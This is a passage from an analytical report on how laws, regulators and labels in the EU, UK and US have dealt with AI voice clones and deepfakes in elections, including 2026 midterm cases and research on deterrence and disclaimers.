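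A German ruling suggests how courts could apply such rights to copies. In March 2025 a Frankfurt appeals court considered deepfake ads using the likeness and voice of the television doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen. It held that once Meta knew of one unlawful video, it had to remove near-identical ones without waiting for a new notice. Brazil's election court wrote a similar rule for 2026.

### The Commission's cases against platforms

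The Commission has used the Digital Services Act on elections several times, mostly to request information. In March 2024 it asked eight services, including Facebook, TikTok and X, how they were handling generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the automated manipulation of voters. On 30 April 2024, 37 days before the European Parliament elections began, it opened formal proceedings against Meta. It suspected Meta of failures in handling deceptive advertising and disinformation, and objected that the company was withdrawing a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow elections in real time.

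The Commission opened its second election case, against TikTok, on 17 December 2024. Eleven days earlier, Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled the presidential election after the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu surged on TikTok. The case concerned recommendations and political advertising, not voice cloning. Both election cases were still open at the end of 2025.

The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025, 718 days after opening the investigation. It fined X over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The decision was not about an election, though misleading verification badges can make an impostor more convincing. Abbas and colleagues cite the Act as one example of a law whose enforcement can differ substantially from its text.

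These proceedings are useful because they push a platform to build systems that respond quickly to future clips, though they were never meant to remove an existing one. A decision on Meta's or TikTok's conduct would also give other platforms a clearer idea of what the Commission expects.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of Article 50. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe a policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, who regulate its uses rather than the technology itself. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful AI models but had not delivered any when they wrote. They argue that dealing with AI-generated misinformation first needs more technical work.

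Several British laws could apply to a cloned voice in an election:

| Rule | What it covers | Difficulty with an anonymous clip |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about a candidate (1983) | Lies about personal character or conduct, meant to affect the result | Somebody has to identify the publisher |
| Undue influence (rewritten in 2022) | Among other things, deceiving people about how an election is run | Does not cover lies about a politician |
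| Digital imprint (since November 2023) | Requires online campaign material to name its promoter | A forger will ignore it |
| Foreign interference (since December 2023) | Deception on behalf of a foreign power | Prosecutors must prove the foreign link |
| False communications (since January 2024) | Knowingly false messages meant to cause psychological or physical harm | Misleading a voter is not that kind of harm |

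The oldest of these rules provides the most useful remedy, a provisional injunction against anyone who publishes a false statement about a candidate's character. The candidate needs only initial evidence that the statement is false. In a case like that of the fake Keir Starmer recording, the candidate's denial and a comparison of voices might be enough. But the injunction stops a particular person from repeating the statement, so it is of little use until the candidate knows who that person is. It also applies only to candidates in an election, and neither Starmer nor Sadiq Khan was one when the fakes of them appeared in 2023.

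In June 2024, during the campaign for the UK's July general election, a BBC investigation found a group of X accounts making and sharing doctored clips of politicians. One clip laid invented words over a real television interview so that Labour's Wes Streeting seemed to insult his colleague Diane Abbott. The clip fitted the offence in the Representation of the People Act 1983 well, since it attributed false conduct to a candidate during the campaign. No prosecution is publicly known, and the accounts used pseudonyms.

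In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he had joined the rival party Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the police. The video resembled the fake of Connolly, but the 1983 rule did not apply because there was no election. The false communications offence would require proof that the maker intended harm beyond confusion or political embarrassment.

Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has required platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content, including material that amounts to foreign interference. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but it does not order the removal of individual posts. A British candidate therefore has to ask the platform for help, as Connolly did, and Ofcom assesses the platform's systems later.

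The government's Representation of the People Bill, introduced in February 2026, would lower the voting age to 16, tighten the rules on donations and raise the Electoral Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. It would also extend the imprint rules. A larger fine should make parties and registered campaigners more careful, but they already put their names on their material.

The Electoral Commission regulates campaigns but has no power to order a takedown. It worked with the Home Office on a pilot of deepfake-detection software for the elections to the Scottish and Welsh parliaments on 7 May 2026. If the software flagged a fake, the Commission could alert the candidate, the police and the platform, and tell the public. Like New Hampshire's warning in 2024, such an alert can be issued without a defendant, but it must be accurate, and detectors have often mistaken genuine recordings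 for fakes.

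## The 2026 US midterms: cloned voices in open use

In the American midterm campaign, which ended on 3 November 2026, candidates and party committees published the best-known cloned voices under their own names. Identifying these clips did not require detection software, which British officials had tested so that they could warn voters about hidden fakes. Unlike Steve Kramer, who had displayed someone else's phone number and kept quiet for five weeks, the campaigns defended their clips to reporters. One congressman answered a lawyer's letter with another AI video.

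Campaigns used cloned voices openly, so everyone knew whom to sue. In Slovakia, investigators had been stopped because they could not identify who was responsible. But few US laws clearly forbade the campaigns' clips, and no court is known to have ordered a campaign to take one down.

### Two Senate races

In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican congressman who wanted to challenge Georgia's Democratic senator Jon Ossoff, released a campaign video that included a fabricated Ossoff. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) quotes the invented speech, in which Ossoff says he has just voted to keep the government shut down. He adds that people say this will hurt farmers, but he wouldn't know, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." The real Ossoff had voted with most Democratic senators against a Republican bill to fund the government, but he had never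 voiced contempt for farmers.

Georgia had no election deepfake law at the time. A law limited to the 60 or 90 days before an election would not have applied either, because the vote was about a year away. Reuters mentions no label on the clip. Ossoff's campaign took no publicly known legal action, though a few days later it told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use deepfakes to misattribute words to opponents. Collins's spokesperson said his campaign would be "at the forefront embracing new tactics".

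The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, kept closer to its targets' real words. It had already used an AI-made Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, to speak a line that the real Schumer had said to a reporter. By late March 2026 it had released an ad against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. A synthetic Talarico stands before what looks like a Texas flag and recites social media posts that he wrote years ago, including one about radicalised white men and terrorism. He then remarks, "So true. So true." The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in the lower right corner.

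The committee's communications director said Democrats were panicking at "hearing James Talarico's own words". The words were his, but the ad added a tone of voice and a smile to his written posts, and made him appear to endorse again opinions that were several years old. The label was only visual, so anyone who heard the ad without watching the screen got no warning.

Texas's ban covers only the 30 days before an election, so it did not apply to the ad, which Reuters described 220 days before the November vote. If the ad had come out in October, its label would not have been a defence, but a court would have had to decide whether reading one's own posts aloud is an "action that did not occur in reality". Nobody is known to have filed a complaint. Later in the campaign, Talarico's opponent, the Republican nominee Ken Paxton, ran a realistic ad that mixed statements Talarico had made with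 inaccurate ones (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*).

Small local groups could use the same technique. In February 2026 the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, inserted AI-made passages into footage of Governor Abigail Spanberger's reply to the State of the Union address, including one in which she seemed to promise "commie socialist Marxism". Such splices are harder for listeners to catch than a wholly synthetic speech, and the detectors that Gris and colleagues tested in Brazil did worst on recordings with only a few words changed. Spanberger had taken office the month before and was not running for office, so a law that protects only candidates would not have helped her.

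Reuters reviewed public ads and found that Republicans were using the technology more than Democrats. The Democratic Party's national campaign committees had not run similar ads by March, though Gavin Newsom, who had signed California's blocked deepfake laws, often posted deepfake videos mocking President Trump.

### Why federal campaign law did not apply

Ossoff and Talarico were both running for federal office, and the Federal Election Commission enforces the campaign rules for federal races. In September 2024 the commission said that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate covers AI, and it is not publicly known to have changed that position.

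That ban fits secret impersonation much better than an open attack. It forbids candidates and their agents from pretending to act on an opponent's behalf. Anyone who saw the Ossoff clip on the Collins campaign's account could tell that Ossoff had not issued it, even if they believed he had said the words. The ban also does not mention party committees, so it is doubtful that it covers the Talarico ad. In November 2025 the Commission could not have opened a case against anyone, because it had lacked a quorum since the spring.

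Broadcasters can refuse a party committee's ad, a power regulators lack, but they may not censor a candidate's own ad. If Collins had put the fabricated Ossoff on television in an ad that counted as Collins's own appearance, stations would have had to run it as delivered.

### Letters and complaints

Candidates who objected to a clip usually began with a cease-and-desist letter, in which a lawyer demands that someone stop and threatens to sue. The letter has no legal force, so the recipient can ignore it without penalty unless a lawsuit follows. The cease-and-desist letter that the FCC sent to Lingo in 2024 was stronger because it threatened to cut the company off from other carriers.

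| Candidate who objected | Opponent | Step | Days before the vote | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Bichler, North Carolina Senate | Michael Lee | Cease-and-desist letter, August | More than 60 | None reported |
| Vikki Goodwin, Texas lieutenant governor | Dan Patrick | Criminal complaint, 19 September | 45 | Videos removed the next day |
| Rebecca Cooke, US House, Wisconsin | Derrick Van Orden | Cease-and-desist letter, 30 September | 34 | A mocking AI video |

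Cooke's case is the clearest example of invented speech. In August, Van Orden, a Republican congressman, posted a video on X in which an AI-generated Cooke says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to every "illegal alien". Her lawyers accused him of repeatedly posting videos that falsely attributed statements to her. Van Orden replied publicly with an AI-generated duck that wore a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt and yelled "cease and desist".

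The congressman apparently saw little legal risk in the post. Wisconsin requires political committees to label synthetic audio and video, but the penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, and he could argue that a post on X is not a committee's advertisement. Cooke could also have sued for defamation, but viewers might doubt that any candidate would announce a wish for corruption, and a court could treat the line as exaggeration that nobody would take literally. A defamation claim gets weaker as the invented words get more absurd, even if some viewers come away with a worse opinion of the victim.

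Bichler had even less to rely on because, according to Walker, North Carolina has no law against AI in campaign ads. Of the three, only Goodwin went to law enforcement, and only her complaint was followed by a removal. Patrick's campaign dismissed the videos as parody, so it may have been trying to avoid bad publicity more than prosecution.

A month after the election, no court order, fine or criminal charge is publicly known to have come from these three disputes. A lawsuit could still succeed, but it could no longer help anyone in the race. Cooke's letter went out at least 30 days after the August video and 34 days before the election. A federal judge in California once ruled on an urgent request about a deepfake law in 15 days, so a suit filed in August might have produced a ruling before the vote if Cooke had found a law that clearly applied.

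### A forgery charge in New York

In the only known criminal case of 2026 against a candidate over AI-made campaign material, prosecutors used a law that predates AI. On 24 June police arrested Jonathan Rinaldi, who had run unsuccessfully as a Republican for a New York City Council seat in Queens in 2025. ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with third-degree forgery and possession of forged instruments, and that he could face up to two years in prison.

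In the complaint, prosecutors accuse Rinaldi of inventing endorsements. One post announced an endorsement from the Queens Jewish Alliance and used the group's real logo. Another showed a fake New York Post story in which Robert Holden, a Democratic council member, crossed party lines to back him. It included a doctored photograph of the two shaking hands. Prosecutors also cite AI-generated videos that seemed to show endorsements from a police precinct and an elementary school. Rinaldi would neither confirm nor deny making the posts, and he called the arrest an attack on free speech.

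Prosecutors had unusually good evidence of intent. They quote the instruction Rinaldi allegedly typed into an AI tool ("face swap the man on the left") and a recorded call in which he told the head of the alliance that he had to use every tool available. Kramer's jury, by contrast, had to infer his intent from his behaviour and testimony.

Forgery law would be harder to use against a voice clone. New York's law covers a "written instrument", meaning written or printed matter, including online text, that somebody could use to another person's advantage or disadvantage. The statute adds "or the equivalent thereof", so a prosecutor could try to argue that a sound file qualifies, but a cloned endorsement sent as a voice note involves no document. A 2024 New York law also requires labels on deepfakes in campaign material and lets targeted candidates ask a court to block them. Prosecutors did not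 charge Rinaldi under it. They acted 232 days after the 2025 election, which he lost. No verdict is publicly known.

### Club for Growth's petition

Federal telephone law restricted the open use of voice clones. On 31 August 2026, 64 days before the election, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or recorded voices, including AI voices, in calls to mobile phones without the consent that the TCPA normally requires. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the exemption would have covered anyone making non-commercial political calls, not just the group.

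The group offered to accept the conditions that already apply to such calls to home landlines. A caller could make no more than three calls in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated way to opt out and maintain its own do-not-call list. The calls would also have to be free for the recipient.

#### The case for it

Club for Growth argued that the current rules "chill important political speech". It wanted to reach voters in more languages, as Mayor Adams had done in New York with his Mandarin and Yiddish calls, and it said pollsters would get more accurate results if they could reach more people. Its president, David McIntosh, said the FCC already exempts some automated calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments. He thinks a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as a package notice, according to ABC News' *FCC considers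 allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The group also denied that the calls it had in mind were robocalls.

Its best argument concerns the different rules for landlines and mobiles. The landline exemption dates from a 1992 FCC order, issued when few people owned a mobile phone, and it is hard to see why a campaign message should be lawful on one kind of phone and unlawful on the other. The comparison with delivery calls is less convincing, because voters, unlike people who have ordered a package, have done nothing to invite the call.

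The constitutional argument could also backfire in court. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants persuaded the Supreme Court that the TCPA's robocall ban unlawfully favoured calls collecting government-backed debts over political ones. The Court struck out the exception for debt collectors and left the ban on political calls in place.

#### The case against it

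The limit of three calls applies to each caller separately. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, calls the limit meaningless because so many campaigns, political committees and non-profits could each make that many calls. Ten such groups could make 30 calls a month to the same phone. Callers would also have had ten days to honour a request to stop, so someone who opted out on 25 October could have kept getting calls until after the election.

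EPIC, a privacy group that had supported California's deepfake law, told the FCC that no workable definition separates political calls from others. This is a practical problem because fraudsters already pose as campaigns, and one asking for a "donation" would claim the exemption for political calls too.

Schumer raised the objection most relevant to voice cloning, warning that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice to tell voters "at worst, a blatant lie", according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The petition would not have legalised Kramer's robocall, which broke the rules by displaying a false number and hiding its sender. But a group that played a fabricated Ossoff voice while showing its own number and giving its name would have broken neither rule. The consent requirement is the main federal barrier to such a call,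 and voters who did not consent can sue for money under the TCPA without proving that anyone was deceived. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent, even though some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply.

#### What the FCC did

The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) opened the request to public comment on 4 September and set a reply deadline of 19 October, 15 days before the election. Critics suspected the agency meant to rush its decision. The Associated Press reported that a decision could come in late October, and Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". On the day the comment period closed, Schumer urged the agency to refuse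 the request, calling the risk "severe" (Common Dreams' *'The Risk Here Is Severe'* (2026)).

The FCC did not act on the petition. A spokesperson told Al Jazeera that the agency had no plans to move towards an order and that asking for comment was routine, as it broadly is for petitions of this kind. Token Runner found no decision in the official file on 28 October, and no later decision is publicly known. The consent rule therefore applied throughout the campaign. But the FCC is not known to have refused the petition, so Club for Growth could press for an answer before the 2028 presidential election.

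### The FCC's unfinished proposals of 2024

The FCC made two proposals in 2024 for rules on AI in politics, and neither appears to have become law. The first, Rosenworcel's July 2024 disclosure plan, would have required radio and television stations to ask whether a political ad contained AI-made voices or images. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, objected that the agency was imposing new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour", in line with a Democratic National Committee initiative.

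Democratic senators urged the agency that September to finish the rule because some states were about to start voting. Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic Senators Urge FCC to Pass AI Political Ads Proposal* (2024) noted that the rule was not on the agenda for the September meeting, where the commissioners fined Kramer. Donald Trump won the election in November and made Carr, the proposal's leading opponent, chairman. Carr has controlled the agenda since January 2025.

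The other proposal, from August 2024, would have required callers to disclose their use of AI in telephone calls and texts of every kind. Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported it, and AARP argued that a notice during the call would put people on their guard against fraud (Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*). The trade association of political consultants, AAPC (2024), had denounced the fake Biden call but opposed the rule because it thought a disclosure requirement missed the problem of deceptive calls. That criticism is reasonable for forgers, since Kramer would not have added a notice. It is weaker for the campaigns that use cloned voices openly in 2026, because they follow the rules their lawyers tell them about.

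Under Carr, the FCC has focused on the companies that carry calls. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, calls illegal robocalls the agency's top consumer protection priority and blames phone companies that do too little to vet their customers. Better vetting would make it harder for someone like Kramer to place calls, but it would not affect a video that a campaign posts on X.

A Louisiana law, in force since 1 August 2026, requires AI calls that use a public figure's voice to disclose this at the start. Token Runner's survey found no other state election deepfake law that explicitly mentions phone calls. Tennessee and Vermont now require notices at the start and end of AI audio, and those rules may cover calls too.

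### Robocalls and scams

No deceptive robocall with a cloned voice, like the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, is publicly known from the midterm campaign. Some may have gone unnoticed, because a call leaves no copy unless it reaches voicemail, and impersonating a county official in a local race would attract fewer reporters than impersonating a president. But a large campaign would probably have come to light, since the New Hampshire calls became public within a day, and in 2026 voters, journalists and call-screening companies knew what to listen for.

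The law may have helped, but campaigns also had less reason to use the phone. A video on social media costs little, needs nobody's consent and can reach more people than 9,581 calls. It can include the opponent's face as well as the voice.

In mid-October 2026 the FBI warned that scammers could use AI-made voices, images and messages to pose as candidates and campaigns, collect fake donations, sell goods that never arrive and steal personal data. The warning updated one from 2024 and described a general risk. Despite its title, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) describes two schemes that do not depend on a cloned voice. One promises donors a guaranteed return if the candidate wins, and the other sends voters to a false registration page.

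These scammers would be easier to prosecute than a dishonest campaign, because a donor who paid an impostor can show the loss. Federal campaign law also forbids anyone, not just a rival candidate, to raise money by pretending to speak for a candidate, whether with a cloned voice or a forged letter. But the scammers are hard to find because they take care to stay anonymous, while the 2026 campaigns used cloned voices openly.

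## Evidence on whether the laws changed behaviour

Nobody appears to have measured whether any law reduced the number of deceptive voice clones. Researchers have measured the amount of AI content that campaigns publish, who makes the deepfakes that reach the news, and how labels affect the people who see them. Campaigns openly used cloned voices in the 2026 midterms, but this does not prove that the deepfake laws failed, because campaigns might have used more clones, or more deceptive ones, without the laws.

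### AI content in US campaigns

The largest study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), covers text and still images but not audio. It started with a list of 12,977 candidates who ran for federal, state or local office between 2023 and 2025, and gathered enough material from campaign websites, X accounts and an archive of campaign emails to score about 7,100 of them. It used Pangram, a commercial detector, to assess the text and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to assess the images.

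The detectors flagged 7.6% of nearly 30,000 texts and 6.1% of about 104,600 images as AI-made. The researchers also scored each campaign from 0 (no AI) to 1 (all AI). The average for state house candidates was 0.055 in 2023, 0.057 in 2024 and 0.076 in 2025. The average for US House campaigns rose from 0.062 in 2024 to 0.135 in 2025, but only 12 candidates ran in 2025, all in special elections.

Almost none of this material carried a label. The researchers checked a random sample of 505 X posts with images that the detector had flagged and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform. On the campaign websites, they found only one general statement that the site contained AI content.

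The 505 posts are weaker evidence of non-compliance than they appear, because the image detector makes errors. The researchers tested it on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had classed as AI-made. It agreed with the earlier study on 78.3% of them, missed AI in 16.5% and raised a false alarm on 5.2%. Since only half the test images were genuine, it wrongly flagged about one genuine image in ten. At that rate it would have flagged more than 6.1% of the campaign images even if all of them had been genuine. It must therefore raise fewer false alarms on campaign material than in the test, but how many fewer is unknown, and some of the 505 images may be ordinary photographs. Most state laws also require a label only on deceptive material, so an unlabelled AI image may be legal.

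Counts of political ads give firmer evidence of missing labels. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) lists 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in May. Of these 164 ads, 69% had no AI disclaimer. The true share is probably higher, because the project's staff found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers, which favours labelled ads.

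### States with and without a law

Gueorguieva and her colleagues compared how much AI content candidates published in different states, but not how often they labelled it. None of the 505 posts had a label, so the labelling rate did not differ between states.

In a simple comparison, candidates in states with a disclosure law published about 6% more AI content than those in states with no law, and candidates in states with a ban published about 15% more. States differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the laws encouraged AI use. The researchers therefore also compared candidates with others in the same state before its law took effect, and with candidates in other states in the same year. They could do this because fourteen states changed status during the period.

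| Candidates | Difference in AI score under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal office | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State office | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal office | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the federal result is distinguishable from zero. It is also suspiciously large, since it is more than half the average 2024 score for US House campaigns and most of the laws concern only deceptive material. Federal campaigns can afford more lawyers, which might make them more cautious, but some state laws do not apply to them at all. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* reports that the Texas ban covers only state-level races, so it would not have applied to the ad against James Talarico even in October. The researchers warn that the difference does not show that the laws changed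 anyone's behaviour.

The study dates California's regulation from 2024, although the state's 2019 law was already in force and a judge blocked most of the 2024 law five weeks before that year's election. A more basic problem is that the study counts all AI content, while the laws target a small part of it. A candidate who dropped a deceptive deepfake on legal advice but used a chatbot to write the campaign website would be counted the same as one who had never heard of the law.

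The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed deepfake audio because the study excluded video and sound. Campaign spending reports contain little evidence of it. Of the 129 candidates who reported buying AI tools, four paid for software that can produce images or graphics, and the products they bought included ElevenLabs.

### How many cases involve a voice, and how many have a known maker

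Databases of known deepfakes give very different figures for how common AI-generated audio is, largely because their compilers collect different things. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, has tracked 133 election deepfakes in 30 countries. Its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports that 69% have AI-generated audio, including videos with a synthetic soundtrack. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covers 231 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, of which only 24, or 10%, were audio.

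The lower figure partly reflects the sources. Postiglione and colleagues took some of their cases from a Purdue University database that began with videos and images, according to *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). They also left out anything that was not on social media, which would exclude a robocall. They dropped 59 items that were no longer online, so their data cannot show whether takedowns worked.

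The telephone rules that led to Steve Kramer's identification within 17 days apply to even fewer cases. Surfshark (2025), a company that sells privacy software, found AI-voice phone calls in 5% of the election deepfake incidents it analysed, messaging apps in 32% and social media in 92%. An incident could involve several channels.

The best count of who made AI-generated election content is in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation that studies threats to public information. The paper covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024.

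| Source of the AI content | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 46% |
| Candidates and parties | 25% |
| Foreign actors | 20% |
| Others | 9% |

In two-thirds of the incidents, the maker was unknown or foreign, so a domestic court would have struggled to punish anyone. The figures combine voices with other material. They also include lawful uses of AI, so some of the candidates and parties in the table had done nothing a court could punish.

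All these databases depend heavily on the news. The GMF's *Spitting Images* map follows media coverage of deepfakes, so a voice clone that circulated only in one town's WhatsApp groups would probably be missing. GMF tracked 36 deepfakes related to the 2024 US elections and four related to the British election. Those counts are weak evidence about the effect of the two countries' laws, because the American campaign was longer and received far more coverage.

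The laws target realistic attacks, which are a minority of political deepfakes. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered their subject. Only 11.6% were both realistic and negative, while 78.3% were obviously unreal. A law that prevented every realistic attack would have reduced the total by only about a ninth, which would be easy to miss in a growing count.

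OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises a study that found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June 2026, two years after Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes in campaigns. But official campaigning did not begin until August, so the ban may not have covered much of this material.

### Do labels change what voters believe?

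Disclaimer laws are based on the assumption that people who learn a clip is fake will disregard it. Experiments suggest that people generally believe the label but do not fully disregard the clip.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake video of someone seeming to confess to a crime or a moral lapse. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, the video still influenced people who had read the warning.

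*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment with about 1,000 participants in which a warning lowered both people's belief that a video was real and their trust in its information, but had a much smaller effect on trust. After allowing for the other things the researchers varied, the warning accounted for 18% of the variation in how fake people thought the video was and 6% of the variation in how reliable they thought its information was.

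*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with videos of Joe Biden. Participants later remembered accurately which statements had come from videos labelled as deepfakes. This is consistent with the other experiments, since a person can remember that a confession was fake and still think worse of the man who seemed to make it. People who disapproved of Biden were better at remembering what was fake, which suggests that supporters are easier to mislead. This may be relevant to the New Hampshire robocall, which was aimed at Democratic voters.

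Labels seem to have even less effect when the content is an argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages shown with an AI label, a human label or no label. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but they were persuaded about as much as people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). This result applies better to campaigns that use AI openly than to impersonation, because a fake endorsement depends on the speaker's identity, while an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

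Labels also hurt the campaigns that use them. Researchers showed viewers political ads with disclaimers based on two state laws, one of them Michigan's. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that viewers found the promoted candidate less trustworthy and less appealing when a disclaimer appeared. In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the sponsor more than the candidate under attack. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a similar study that included an ad with an AI-made version of the candidate's own voice. A campaign that expects no penalty for omitting the label therefore has a good reason to omit it, which may help explain why so few ads carry one. If states enforced the laws, the harm from labels might persuade campaigns to avoid AI voices altogether.

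Labelling some AI clips may even help forgers, because people who expect fakes to carry a label may take its absence as a sign that a clip is real. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites experiments in which labels increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label.

None of these experiments tested the spoken notice that several laws require in audio. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) used synthetic speech, but it tested a label describing the source as verified, which the researchers attached at random to genuine and fake recordings. It is therefore still unknown how much a warning at the start of a voice note changes what listeners believe.

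### Why deterrence is hard to measure

Researchers cannot count the fakes that a law prevented, so they can only compare the number that appeared with an estimate of how many would have appeared without the law. Several things besides the law affect that estimate.

The number of people able to clone a voice is growing. Sharma and colleagues describe commercial and free tools as widely accessible. If three times as many people could make a convincing clone and a law deterred half of them, the number of clones would still rise by half, and a before-and-after count would make the law appear to have failed.

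Closer monitoring also raises the figures, which may explain part of the 27-fold rise in South Korea's deletion requests between 2024 and 2025. Counts based on news reports can fall when journalists lose interest, even if the number of cases does not.

Platforms also change their rules while legislatures change the law. As Gueorguieva and colleagues note, Meta requires election advertisers to disclose AI-altered content. The rule applies in states with and without a deepfake law, so if it made advertisers more honest everywhere, a comparison between states would show no difference. In addition, 16 of the 26 state laws in the study date from 2024, when the fake Biden call made campaigns aware of the risk.

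WBHM's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* reports that the expected wave of deceptive deepfakes did not really arrive that year. The new laws may have helped, but deceptive deepfakes were also fewer than expected in places without such laws, which included most countries and about 30 of the 50 US states.

An election-window ban offers a better test, because deceptive fakes should become rarer on the day the window opens if the ban works. That effect would be hard to see in the 2024 data. Postiglione and colleagues found that 149 of their 231 deepfakes appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August, just after the 90-day windows in several states had opened. The timing may reflect the Democratic convention, which was about to start, rather than the bans, since they also found that deepfakes tended to cluster before major political events. Most of the deepfakes were also images, many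 of which the bans would not have covered. A fair test would require each poster's location and a count limited to deceptive material, and nobody appears to have published one.

### Who has something to lose

The best evidence for deterrence comes from interviews with people who make political AI content. *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. It quotes an Indian influencer who became more careful about facts after an arrest, and founders of AI companies who had turned down "unethical" requests because of the legal risk. One of the founders, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, at first refused political clients after a deepfake of an actress caused a national scandal, and later put a visible watermark on his work.

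These interviews suggest that legal risk changes the kind of AI content people make more than the amount. Indian creators made the use of AI obvious, for example by making a candidate look like a cartoon, because an obvious fake was less likely to bring a defamation case and persuaded people just as well. If American campaigns reasoned the same way, the laws could have reduced hidden impersonation while the total amount of AI content kept growing. The evidence for this is limited, because the people who described fear of the law had agreed to be interviewed and ran businesses under their own names, and they often feared defamation cases or bad publicity rather than a deepfake law.

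Investigators can also find phone companies and calling firms, which have licences and customers to lose. After the New Hampshire robocall, Lingo changed how it vouches for numbers, and two calling firms agreed to have staff listen to campaign recordings. These new duties are a documented change in behaviour. The lack of any known call like Kramer's in the 2026 midterms is weaker evidence, since campaigns had moved to video.

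The evidence against deterrence is strongest for makers who have no public reputation to protect. *Generative Propaganda* found that fear of legal action did little to restrain anonymous accounts, which can delete old posts and change names, or groups in countries that will not prosecute them. The IPIE figures suggest that such makers account for most known incidents. Makers who are identified are not always deterred either. Kramer had a career in politics and was identified within weeks, yet he still refuses to pay. Derrick Van Orden, a sitting congressman, responded to a legal threat over one AI video by posting a second.
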